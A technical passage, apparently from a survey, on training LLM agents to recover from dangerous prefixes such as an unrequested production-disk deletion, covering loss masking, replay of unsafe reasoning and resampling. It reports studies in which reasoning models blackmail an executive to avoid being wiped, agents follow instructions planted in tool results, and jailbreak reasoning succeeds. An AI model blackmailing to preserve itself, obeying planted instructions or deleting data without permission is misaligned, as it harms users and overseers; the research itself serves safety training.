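The weight is positive, so the update makes the dangerous prefix more likely. Each token that the agent itself wrote in a successful rollout has the same weight, 1/400 = 0.0025, so the update reinforces each token of the delete command as strongly as each token of a cancellation.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two alternatives to dividing by each rollout's own length. The table shows all three methods applied to the example.

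| Each rollout's terms divided by | Weight per token in a recovery | Weight per token in a failure | Net weight per prefix token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own length | +1/400 | −1/800 | +0.0025 |
| The group's total length | +1/2,400 | −1/2,400 | 0 |
| Nothing | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If the recoveries were the longer rollouts, perhaps because the agent checks the damage and writes a report, the value in the first row would be −0.0025. The update would then make the whole dangerous prefix less likely, including its harmless steps, such as listing the volumes. The direction of the effect would depend only on which rollouts were longer.

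RECAP divides by the group's total length, so its prefix terms would cancel at first even without a mask. Clipping can break this cancellation when the trainer makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts. The first update changes weights that all tokens share, so the ratio r for a prefix token may move away from 1. Suppose the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. If r falls to 0.7, the two negative terms are clipped and have no gradient, while the two positive terms contribute 0.7 each, or +1.4 in total before division. If r rises to 1.3, the positive terms are clipped and the negative ones contribute −2.6 in total. In both cases, the update pushes the token's probability back towards its old value, so it would resist a fall in the probability of the delete command even if that fall came from learning to act more safely.

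When a group mixes different prefixes, the advantages on the prefix tokens don't cancel out. Suppose two rollouts start from a deletion that takes ten minutes and both stop it in time, while two others start from a deletion that takes nine seconds and neither does. The tokens specific to the slow deletion get a total advantage of +2, and those specific to the fast one get −2, so the policy would learn to start deletions that are easy to stop. Masking the prefix tokens prevents this, although the advantages of the continuations would still partly reflect how hard their prefixes were to recover from.

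### Experiments with and without a mask

An early comparison suggested that masking errors out of the loss makes little difference to accuracy. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics problems. At the start of each solution step, a program sometimes inserted a quantity that could not yet be calculated, followed by a marker for going back. When the insertion probability was one half, the models averaged 97.5% accuracy without masking and 97.7% with it. Models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions averaged 91.8%.

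Masking did reduce how often the models made errors. Without it, the models trained at this rate went back about two to four times per problem. When the insertion probability was 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem even without a mask. Ye and colleagues explain that each step in that training data still had a 0.8 chance of being error-free, so the models learned to prefer correct steps. Recovery training may not offer this protection, because if every training episode on a certain kind of server opens with a deletion, unmasked imitation teaches the policy that deletion is the normal first move. In mathematics, a corrected error also wastes only a few tokens, whereas a delete command may do damage before the agent cancels it.

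The mask also did not make correction easier to learn. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models already trained on error-free solutions, using LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. Accuracy did not improve significantly with or without a mask.

Two studies of tool-using agents found modest benefits from masking. In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to analyse Earth-observation data. A larger Qwen3 model wrote the demonstrations, some of which included failed actions and later corrections. Masking kept the failed actions in the context but left them out of the loss. In the table, "error turns" is the percentage of the agent's turns that triggered an error.

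| Training data | Accuracy, 4B | Error turns, 4B | Accuracy, 8B | Error turns, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.8 | 45.8 | 19.3 | 53.1 |
| Error-free demonstrations | 33.5 | 57.4 | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| Errors and corrections, no mask | 37.5 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 23.7 |
| Errors and corrections, errors masked | 41.5 | 31.6 | 46.6 | 18.0 |

Most of the reduction in errors came from including errors and corrections in the training data. Masking reduced error turns by a further five to six percentage points in both models. Its effect on accuracy is less certain because the gains amount to about seven of the 176 test tasks for one model and three for the other. *SWE-Lego* (2026) found similar gains for coding agents, with success rates rising by 2.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points for a 32-billion-parameter one.

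*SWE-Lego* chooses which steps to mask by searching the terminal output for error messages. That method would miss the disk deletion, because the delete command succeeds and returns no error. In recovery training, the trainer knows which tokens came from outside the policy and can mask all of them, whether or not they caused an error.

Masking can also remove useful training signal. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) steers the policy towards particular tokens while it solves mathematics problems. Leaving the steered positions out of the loss lowered single-attempt accuracy from 65.6% to 63.8%. However, this also changed the weight of the remaining tokens, which may have contributed to the drop.

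*From Trajectories to Prefixes* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small agent on the forced tokens, which come from a stronger model's successful runs. In TextCraft, a game about crafting items, the agent succeeded 81.6% of the time when the prefix tokens were in the loss and 66.3% when only the continuation was. Much of that gain may be ordinary imitation, since fine-tuning on the stronger model's runs alone reached 83.9%. The method gives the prefix a positive weight even when the continuation fails. This makes sense for a good prefix, but in the disk-deletion example it would teach the policy to delete the volume whether or not it then recovered.

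### Masking a multi-turn agent

An agent's transcript alternates between several kinds of text, so the mask has to switch on and off. For the disk example, it would look like this:

| Part of the transcript | Mask |
|---|---|
| System prompt and the employee's request | 0 |
| Inserted reasoning and commands, including the delete command | 0 |
| Tool results, before and after the policy takes over | 0 |
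| The policy's own reasoning and commands | 1 |
| The policy's final report to the employee | 1 |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. A mask that puts 1 on every assistant turn and 0 on everything else would include the forced tokens in the loss, because they are in assistant turns. Zhu and colleagues instead set the mask to 0 for every assistant token before the first one that the current policy generates. If the prefix ends partway through a turn, the mask has to switch from 0 to 1 at that point.

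Tool results stay masked throughout because the policy did not choose them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in gradient size when unexpected tool output enters the loss. In *Youtu-LLM* (2025), adding web-research transcripts without a mask raised a model's average score from 26.2% to 27.5%. Masking the tool results, system prompts and user queries raised it to 29.6%.

The policy may also make new mistakes after it takes over. It might delete a second volume, then cancel both deletions and earn a positive advantage. In successful rollouts like this one, Ouyang and colleagues set the advantage of the mistaken turns to zero so that the update does not reinforce them. In unsuccessful rollouts, the mistakes keep their advantage, so training can still discourage them. The trainer would need a way to detect that the second deletion was a mistake, since it too would return no error.

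Masking the reward term alone may not be enough. Many trainers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model from which training began. A common form of the penalty for each token is:

φ = q − log q − 1, where q = π_ref / π

Here π_ref and π are the probabilities that the reference model and the policy give the token. The penalty is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. It is not multiplied by an advantage, so it does not cancel across a group. If training makes the delete command's key token ten times less likely, q is 10 and the penalty is about 6.7, compared with only about 1.4 if training makes the token ten times more likely (q = 0.1). On forced tokens, the penalty would therefore discourage the policy from becoming less likely to start the deletion. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which masks the final answers in reasoning problems,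 applies its mask to this penalty as well as to the reward term. Ouyang and colleagues keep the penalty when they change a turn's advantage, which is more reasonable there because the policy wrote those turns itself. A trainer should also mask any term that makes the policy match a teacher's predictions at every position, such as the one Jiang and colleagues study, unless the aim is to teach something about the prefix.

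The choice of divisor for the loss also matters. *Guided-RLVR* divides by the number of unmasked tokens when it uses GRPO but by the original token count when it uses DAPO, so the same mask affects the remaining tokens differently. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) masks shared prefixes and divides by the number of remaining tokens, which concentrates each rollout's credit on the part the policy wrote.

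Masking mistakes are easy to miss because training usually continues without an error. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, gives a chapter to a masking bug that "silently kills" supervised fine-tuning. The simplest check is to print only the tokens whose mask is 1 and read them. They should be exactly the tokens the policy wrote after taking over, and their count should match the number it sampled. *Selective Rollout* builds the mask during the rollout and stores it with the token identifiers, so there is no need to work out later who wrote each token.

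A common error is to misalign the mask by one position. A language model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the output at the last forced token predicts the first token of the policy's own text. A mask that is off by one may include the last token of the delete command in the update or leave out the first token of the recovery. The trainer can test for this by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at each position. The gradient should be exactly zero wherever the next token is forced, and normally nonzero wherever the policy sampled the next token and the advantage is not zero.

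It also helps to track the probability the policy assigns to a fixed set of dangerous prefixes during training. These probabilities will change even with a correct mask, because the prefix and the continuation depend on the same weights. But a steady rise would be a reason to inspect the mask and to check whether the agent has started sending dangerous commands more often on ordinary tasks.

### What the policy can still learn from the prefix

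Training still changes how the policy processes the prefix when the prefix is masked out of the loss. In a transformer, attention lets each new token use information computed at earlier positions. *Prefix Grouper* (2025) works through the gradients for rollouts with a shared prefix. The loss has no direct gradient at the model's final outputs for the prefix, but gradients from the continuation flow back through attention into the model's computations at the prefix positions. Recovery training depends on these gradients because the policy has to learn which features of the prefix indicate danger. They can also teach it to detect features that indicate another author.

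The masked loss, like the rewards, cannot separate the danger rule from the foreignness rule when both lead to the same continuations. Masking also did not prevent the failure that Wu and colleagues found in arithmetic.

Masking can even make a model rely on a cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) placed an invented token throughout a training corpus and masked the loss wherever the model had to predict it. The model read the token but was never trained to write it, so it learned to condition on the token without learning to produce it. A second model was trained identically but without the mask. After both were fine-tuned on risky advice, the masked model was markedly safer under an ordinary system prompt. The researchers do not know why the mask helped, and an invented token is a much clearer signal than a writing style. Still, masking a foreign prefix puts the policy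 in a similar position, because the policy repeatedly reads a style that it is never trained to write.

Importance weighting, the standard correction for training on text from another source, does not solve the problem either. It multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the token's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under whatever produced it. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this correction for a milder mismatch, which arises because training systems often use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute updates, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with the same weights. A token-level correction adjusts the probability of the next token given the prefix but "does not reweight the distribution of the prefix itself". In recovery training, the current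 policy writes the continuation, so its token-level ratios are already close to 1, and the correction would leave inserted prefixes as common as the trainer made them.

Correcting the prefix distribution would mean weighting the whole rollout by the product of the ratios for every forced token. In the earlier audit example, the policy's total surprise at the 200-token prefix was 225 nats. If the model that wrote it had an average surprise of 0.4 nats per token, or 80 nats in total, the weight would be:

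e^(80 − 225) = e^(−145) ≈ 10^(−63)

The rollout would contribute essentially nothing. Even if the policy had written the prefix itself, exact weighting would restore the deletion's natural frequency of one in 5,000 runs. The trainer would again have too few examples, which was the reason for inserting prefixes.

Exact weights are also unstable in practice. Yu and colleagues measured how much the two programs disagreed on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A few tokens had such large ratios that the error bound was more than twenty times as large with the exact correction as with no correction. Limiting the largest ratios reduces the variance but introduces bias. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, even a token-level correction with clipped weights gave much noisier gradients than PrefixRL. Masking is therefore the better way to use a foreign prefix, but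 the trainer still has to change the text or its source to make the prefix less recognisable.

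## Replaying the policy's own dangerous moments

A trainer can also wait for the policy to reach a dangerous point on its own, save what it had written, and start new rollouts from there. The policy then practises on its own words and mistakes, so writing style no longer distinguishes the dangerous episodes. This has worked well for reasoning models whose failures were already common. It takes much more compute when failures are rare, and as the policy improves, the saved text stops matching what it would now write.

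### Training on the states the learner reaches

The principle is older than language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) covers programs that learn to act by imitating an expert. The errors of such programs accumulate, as they did in the self-driving cars described earlier. If a program trained only on the expert's runs errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, T²ε is 100, so in the worst case every step goes wrong.

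Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The trainer adds the answers to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats. The extra cost is then at most about:

uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the maximum extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and in the worst case the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. In the disk example, u is small only while the storage system still accepts the cancel command.

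Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. When a simple controller learned only from a human's laps, more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all similar and contained no examples of getting back from the edge. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each with one lap of new data, the controller never fell off.

The controller's input was only an image of the track, which looks much the same whoever steered the kart there, but an agent's input includes its transcript, which can reveal who wrote it. Replaying the policy's own text removes this cue. If the tokens and the policy's weights are unchanged, the policy processes a replayed prefix exactly as it would a live one, so a recovery learned from the replay also applies to the live case. But training changes the weights, and retokenizing saved text can produce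 different tokens.

### How *Self-ReSET* collects unsafe reasoning

*Self-ReSET* applies the principle to reasoning models without tools:

1. The policy makes 16 attempts at each request.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels each token of the reasoning according to whether the text up to that point is safe. The method describes this as live monitoring, though in the experiments the guard read each piece of reasoning after the policy had finished it.
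3. If the guard flags two tokens in a row, the trainer cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores the opening together with the request.
4. The store holds 256 openings and discards the oldest when it is full.
5. New rollouts start from stored openings whenever there are any, and otherwise from ordinary requests. A rollout earns 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one, and only its new tokens enter the update.

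Rollouts that begin from a stored opening never add to the store, which prevents failures from building on earlier failures.

The training set had 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests, all plainly worded. The table compares the result with DAPO, which used no prefixes, and RECAP, the fixed-prefill baseline. It shows the percentage of safe answers, scored by a different guard model from the one used in training. In the rows marked "unsafe start", the policy had to continue from 500 tokens of unsafe reasoning by the same model.

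| Model and test | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-7B, WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DSQwen-7B, unsafe start | 13.0 | 19.8 | 45.0 |
| DSLlama-8B, WildJailbreak | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| DSLlama-8B, unsafe start | 22.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, unsafe start | 43.4 | 40.6 | 83.0 |

The unsafe-start test comes closer than any other test in this work to measuring whether a policy can recover from its own unsafe beginnings, and replay helped all three models a great deal. However, the prefixes probably came from each model before training. The percentages are consistent with the same 131 prefixes for every version of DSQwen-7B, 123 for DSLlama-8B and 106 for Qwen3-8B. These counts are close to the number of the 250 WildJailbreak prompts that each untrained model answered unsafely. So the test probably measures how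 well the trained policies recover from an earlier version's mistakes, which may differ from the ones they still make.

Replay training also helped with text the model hadn't written itself. The H-CoT attack prompts contain reasoning, collected from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, that gradually makes a harmful request seem acceptable. Most of these attacks still succeeded, but DSLlama-8B answered 37% of them safely after replay training, compared with 10.5% after RECAP and 1% after DAPO.

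### Whether authorship explains the gain

The comparison with RECAP does not isolate the effect of who wrote the prefixes. RECAP's code was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it, using DSQwen-7B to write the unsafe prefixes for all three policies. When DSQwen-7B was itself the policy, those prefixes came from its own starting weights and were hardly foreign, yet replay had its largest lead on WildJailbreak with this model, at 16.4 percentage points. The lead was only 1.6 points for DSLlama-8B, whose fixed prefixes were foreign, but RECAP had already brought that model to 93%, which left little room for improvement.

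For DSQwen-7B, then, most of the lead must come from something other than who wrote the prefixes. RECAP used the same prefixes throughout training, while replay updated its prefixes to reflect the policy's current failures. Replay also concentrated on the requests the policy was still getting wrong, and it cut each prefix where the trouble began instead of at a fixed length. RECAP added over-cautious prefixes to harmless requests, which replay did not, and it made six passes through the data instead of three. Isolating the effect of authorship would take two runs with the same requests, cutting rule and schedule for renewing prefixes, differing only in who wrote them.

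The result agrees with the SCoRe experiments, in which a model learned to fix its old mistakes while getting worse at fixing new ones. In both cases, training on the model's current mistakes seems to matter more than training on mistakes that an earlier version of the same model made.

### FATE and repairs that start again

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) presents FATE, a method for tool-using agents. FATE runs the current policy on a set of tasks and collects the policy's failures. In one example, a user asks the agent to copy a flight arrival time from an email into a travel note. The email also contains an instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to send it.

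The same policy then receives a prompt with the task, the failed run and feedback on what went wrong, and writes eight corrected runs. Where the task can be executed, the trainer resets the environment, runs each correction from the start, and scores it on security, task completion, avoidance of needless refusals and valid tool use. The trainer drops any correction that falls below a minimum on any of the last three scores. It also drops any that another correction beats on one score and at least equals on the rest. The policy first imitates the best of the remaining corrections, then trains on new ones with reinforcement learning. The whole procedure runs twice by default.

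The table gives results in percent for Qwen3-8B on held-out tasks. The first two columns come from AgentDojo, where tool results contain planted instructions, and the last comes from AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful.

| Training | Followed planted instruction | Completed the user's task | Complied with harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 13.2 | 71.9 |
| Imitating the failed runs | 83.4 | 10.8 | 75.0 |
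| Own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8 | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| FATE | 54.0 | 39.2 | 12.5 |

FATE made the agent considerably safer, though it still followed more than half of the planted instructions. The filter mattered because, when repairs were chosen for security alone, the attack rate was similar, at 55.2%, but the agent completed only 28.6% of its tasks. Rewarding recovery carries the same risk, because an agent could cancel the deletion and then leave the employee's job unfinished.

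The policy's own corrections worked slightly better than a stronger model's. But this comparison varies only the source of the correction, so it doesn't test the confound in recovery training, which is the source of the mistake.

A larger limitation of FATE for recovery training is that the policy never continues from the failure. FATE treats the failed run as text to revise and starts the correction from a clean environment. In the disk deletion case, it would teach the agent to check what the volume holds before deleting it, which is worth learning, but the agent would get no practice at cancelling a deletion already under way. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) stays closer to the original run by pairing prefixes from the base agent's own runs with audited safe actions. But its prefixes stop just before the agent answers the final user message, so they also end before the mistake the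 training is meant to correct.

### Restoring the machine as well as the text

If the prefix ends with a deletion in progress but the trainer has only pasted in the text, the policy's cancel command will fail because there is nothing to cancel.

Zhu and colleagues solved this for coding agents by replaying the run. They feed the agent's saved responses, one step at a time, through the same parser and environment that handle its live responses. The parser extracts each command, the environment executes it, and the files, tool outputs and conversation build up as they did before. The current policy takes over after the last saved step. This method needs no snapshot of the machine, and the saved text for a batch takes up at most about 16 megabytes by their estimate. Replay also saves time because the model doesn't regenerate the saved steps. The average training step for Qwen3-14B fell from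 1,597 to 1,405 seconds.

Their aim was efficiency, not safety. They sample eight rollouts per task and try to bring the success rate close to a half, where the rewards are most informative. With k successes among N rollouts, the average squared advantage in their version of GRPO is:

k(N − k) / (N − 1)²

For N = 8, this is 16/49 with four successes and 7/49 with one or seven. When most rollouts fail, the trainer restarts the task from the opening of a successful run. When most succeed, it restarts from the opening of a failed one, which is a form of recovery training on the policy's own errors. In a mathematics experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary training took 211 steps to reach its best training score. Using only successful openings reduced this to 186 steps, and using both kinds reduced it to 110. The failed openings therefore seem to have helped, although the experiment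 measured how fast the model learned the task and did not measure recovery separately.

A recovery trainer could borrow their method of setting the prefix length. If the policy recovers from a kind of failure much more than half the time, the next prefixes include more of the failed run, and if it rarely recovers, they include less. For the disk agent, an easier prefix might end right after the delete command, and a harder one might end after the agent has also told the employee that the clean-up is going well.

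Replay works only if the environment responds as it did the first time. Zhu and colleagues saw no failures specific to replay but warn that unpredictable tools could cause them. When Tian and colleagues reran shell prefixes, about two thirds failed to reproduce their original outputs. In the disk example, a fresh server might give the volumes new identifiers, so the saved delete command would return an error. Smaller differences could pass unnoticed. If the agent's saved reasoning mentions 412 gigabytes in use and the new output shows 398, the policy could learn to use such mismatches as a cue, since they occur only in replayed, dangerous episodes. The policy should also take over while the deletion has as much time left as it had originally.

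### When saved text comes back as different tokens

A policy reads and writes token identifiers, not characters, and several sequences of tokens can produce the same text. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the example of a model that samples "he" and then "llo", although the standard encoding is the single token "hello". If the trainer saves the word as text and encodes it again, the policy receives a token it did not write.

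Changes in tokenization can disrupt training even without inserted prefixes. *AT²PO* (2026) traced unstable agent training on Qwen3-4B mainly to these changes, and keeping the original tokens stabilised it. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured the effect on a single update. In a small model learning addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of rollouts. Splits near the start of a rollout had more effect than splits near the end.

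Ordinary re-encoding changes far fewer tokens than that. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded real rollouts, up to 5.2% of the rollouts changed, but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. At 0.08%, a 200-token prefix would contain 0.16 altered tokens on average. The rollouts were short mathematics answers without tool calls, but the results suggest that re-encoding alone changes tokens too rarely to be a dependable cue.

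Rebuilding tool calls is more worrying because it can change every prefix in the same way. Agent software usually converts a command into a structured record, and turning the record back into text can change the spacing, the order of the arguments, or "false" to "False". Suppose the policy writes its commands without a space after each colon, and the software adds one. If the policy would have added that space 1% of the time, the first added space has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. Every replayed delete command then has the extra spaces, but the commands in live, harmless rollouts don't have them. The policy could learn to recover when it sees the extra spaces, which would be the foreignness rule again, even though the policy chose every word.

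Templates that turn a conversation into tokens can do the same. Hugging Face checked 19 of them and found that one, the Qwen3 template, puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call only while that call is the last message. Once a tool result follows, the template removes the block from the earlier text.

The remedy is to save the token identifiers instead of rebuilding them from text. *ProRL Agent* (2026) carries the identifiers and their probabilities through the whole training system and encodes only new material, such as tool results. But the tokens the policy generates can differ from those it later receives as input. In the setups that *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes, the agent software sends the whole conversation back as text at each turn, so the policy may choose its next action based on a re-encoded version of its earlier ones. In that case, restoring the original tokens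 would give the policy a history it never received. For a replayed prefix, the trainer should save the exact input to the policy's last call before the cut, followed by the tokens the policy sampled in response.

A guard can add another mismatch if it splits text into tokens differently from the policy. For example, the first token a Qwen guard flags may end in the middle of a Llama policy's token. Moving the cut to the nearest boundary between the policy's tokens avoids a fragment that the policy would rarely produce.

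### The cost of 500 prefixes

Suppose the policy reaches some kind of dangerous moment once in every 2,000 rollouts. Collecting 500 prefixes then takes about:

500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000 rollouts

If training makes dangerous moments ten times rarer, collecting the next 500 takes about 10 million rollouts. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per rollout, the cost rises from $100,000 to $1 million, and it keeps rising as the policy gets safer.

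Ordinary training produces many of these rollouts anyway, but not quickly enough. *Self-ReSET* used 64 requests per step with 16 attempts each, or 1,024 rollouts. If one rollout in 2,000 is dangerous, training at that size yields about one prefix every two steps, and after the tenfold fall, about one every 20. The method avoided this problem because its models failed so often at the start. DSQwen-7B gave unsafe answers to about 60% of one set of plainly harmful requests and 77% of another. FATE's agents also failed very often at the start. Neither study shows that replay is practical for failures as rare as the disk deletion.

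Trainers can raise the rate by choosing tasks in which the policy is more likely to act dangerously, such as those involving servers with misleading labels. The policy still writes the text itself, but whatever makes these tasks risky can become a new cue. If every dangerous episode takes place on a badly labelled server, the policy may learn to cancel whatever it is doing there, so the training also needs harmless deletions on servers with equally bad labels.

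Errors by the guard increase the number of rollouts needed. *Self-ReSET* checked its guard on 2,935 reasoning prefixes, using GPT-4o as the judge. It reports that 94.2% of the prefixes the guard flagged were unsafe, and that the guard missed 904 unsafe ones. Those figures imply that the guard caught about 65% of the unsafe prefixes, so collecting 500 at the rate above would take about 1.5 million rollouts. The missed prefixes are also likely to be the subtler ones, which the policy most needs to practise on.

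The high precision would not carry over to ordinary agent runs, because nearly nine in ten of the prefixes in that check were unsafe. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless rollouts. In a million rollouts with 500 real dangers, it would find about 325 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 30 for each danger it finds. These false alarms do real damage if the trainer assumes that every flagged prefix calls for recovery, but limited damage if the reward depends on what actually happened, since the policy then earns reward for continuing a harmless job. In the disk example, a guard that reads only the transcript may not detect a problem, but because the trainer built the server, they can check directly whether the deleted volume held live data.

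### Stale prefixes and dangers the policy never reaches

Limiting the store to 256 prefixes keeps them recent only when failures are common. At half a prefix per step, the store takes about 500 steps to turn over, and after a tenfold fall in the danger rate it takes about 5,000. Limiting the prefixes by age leaves very few. A trainer who kept only those from the last 50 steps would have about 26 at first and two or three later.

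Whether old prefixes are a problem depends on how the policy has changed. If it has become ten times less likely to write a prefix, the total surprise rises by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Spread over 200 tokens, this is barely noticeable, and it is far less than the 100 nats of excess surprise in the earlier example of a foreign prefix. If the policy's style has also drifted, by 0.1 nats per token for example, that adds 20 nats over the same 200 tokens and may become a usable cue. Trainers can measure this by periodically recomputing the surprise of the stored prefixes. A prefix can also keep a familiar style but contain a mistake that the policy no longer makes, in which case training on it leaves less time for the mistakes the policy still makes.

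Old prefixes still have some use. DAgger keeps all its earlier data, and including a few old failures in each batch may keep the policy from repeating them. The policy writes a new continuation each time and the environment scores it, so the feedback is accurate for the situation in the prefix even when the prefix is old.

Replay cannot cover a danger that the policy never reaches during training. If a danger never appears in a million rollouts, its rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million (the 95% upper limit), which would mean up to 300 cases over 100 million runs in deployment. Some dangers will also depend on tools or servers that the training environment does not include. For these, the trainer still has to supply the dangerous prefix.

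Including even a few prefixes written by the policy itself can make foreign prefixes safer to use. Suppose half of all training episodes are dangerous and a tenth of those open with the policy's own text. The foreignness rule then fails in 5% of episodes, which lowers average reward by 0.05 if each failure lowers reward by 1. That is 250 times the 0.0002 loss in the earlier example, where the policy's own text produced dangerous openings only by chance. Fifty saved prefixes, each replayed many times, could provide those episodes for about 100,000 rollouts. However, the policy might memorise the fifty prefixes, or learn to recognise only the kinds of danger they contain and still rely on foreign writing to detect the rest.

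## Having the policy resample or rewrite the prefix

Some dangers are too rare in ordinary runs for collecting them to be practical. The trainer can still get the policy to write the dangerous prefix by sampling many attempts from a chosen point, temporarily instructing it to begin the dangerous action, or having it restate another model's prefix. The words then come from the policy, but it may have written them under conditions that no longer hold when the training episode starts.

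### Sampling until the danger appears

To get a dangerous deletion by resampling, the trainer pauses an ordinary run at a point such as just after the agent lists the storage volumes. The policy writes many continuations from there, and the trainer keeps those that send a delete command for the production volume. The trainer then runs the command so that the deletion is under way when the episode starts.

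If the policy goes wrong at that point with probability p, each prefix takes 1/p attempts on average. With p = 1/5,000 and 100 tokens per attempt, that comes to 500,000 tokens per prefix. Sampling complete runs of 10,000 tokens each until the same thing happens would take 50 million.

Sampling in stages takes far fewer attempts. Suppose the deletion requires three missteps. The agent skips its usual inspection (1 in 20), assumes that the largest volume is an old test copy (1 in 25), and deletes it without asking (1 in 10). All three happen once in 20 × 25 × 10 = 5,000 attempts. A trainer who samples one misstep at a time, continuing from each success, needs only about 20 + 25 + 10 = 55 short attempts. This distorts the result slightly, because the first success at one stage may be one that rarely leads to the next misstep. Keeping several successes at each stage, and favouring those that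 most often lead to the next misstep, reduces the distortion.

Resampling in a single stage leaves almost nothing off-policy. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes the text y at the chosen point, and P(D) the total probability of all the dangerous texts there. The texts that the trainer keeps then have the distribution:

q(y) = π(y) / P(D)

Keeping only the dangerous texts makes each of them more common by the same factor, so they have the same mix of wording and mistakes as the policy's natural failures. With P(D) = 1/5,000, the gap between ln q(y) and ln π(y) is 8.5 nats for every kept text. No method that always produces the danger can have a smaller average gap, so this is a useful benchmark for methods that need less compute.

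A badly chosen filter can undo this advantage. If the trainer keeps only continuations containing the phrase "old test copy", the phrase becomes a sign of danger. The trainer can avoid this by checking which volume the command deletes instead. Raising the sampling temperature to 2 increases the probability of a one-in-a-thousand choice between two tokens to about 3%, but it also makes unlikely words more common in the rest of the text.

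A trainer could also try to create the danger by removing a safe step, such as the inspection. However, Macar and colleagues found that reasoning models often bring back an idea after someone removes it. Statements about self-preservation stayed away after about one to four rounds of resampling, while important planning statements were harder to remove. An agent that skips its inspection may therefore carry it out a few steps later, and the trainer would have to keep resampling until it no longer does.

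### Why a sentence has to fit its context

Macar and colleagues also compared resampled sentences with inserted ones. In their main scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant. It reads that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Reasoning models sometimes respond by blackmailing the executive. The researchers used a second scenario to test whistleblowing.

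The researchers added sentences to the model's reasoning that might discourage this behaviour, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the resampled version, the model wrote a batch of candidates at the insertion point, and the researchers kept those close to the meaning they wanted.

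Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences from the same model's other runs all had effects near zero on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. A sentence therefore didn't have a large effect just because the same model had written it. The researchers used the five most influential positions in each piece of reasoning, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

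The immediate reactions differed less than the final outcomes. The table shows how often the model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan, based on the text just before and after the insertion. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
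|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones. In many of these cases, the model probably went back to its original plan later.

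The same sentence in the same place would have the same effect whoever wrote it, so the resampled sentences must have differed in content from the handwritten ones. The published examples suggest that the resampled sentences responded to the thought just before them. In one, the model considers whether the executive's lover could get hold of a passcode. The resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative", and the model drops the idea. In another, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could go anywhere, follows a remark about the same passcode, and the model carries on as before.

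Resampling may also introduce a selection effect. It can supply a doubting sentence only where the model is reasonably likely to express doubt, and the model may be easier to sway at those points. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the less consistently Claude Opus 4.5 held a trivial preference, the more easily a prefill shifted it, though the model was no better or worse at detecting the prefill in those cases.

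Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities so that it could write likely sentences, but these still had less effect than resampled ones. Prefixes selected only for low surprise may therefore still be text that the policy would not have written at that point.

The advantage of resampling only partly carried over to mathematics, where models ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones. This may be because a mathematical correction depends less on the text just before it. Resampled sentences still had a slightly larger average local effect, scoring 3.84 versus 3.49 on a five-point scale.

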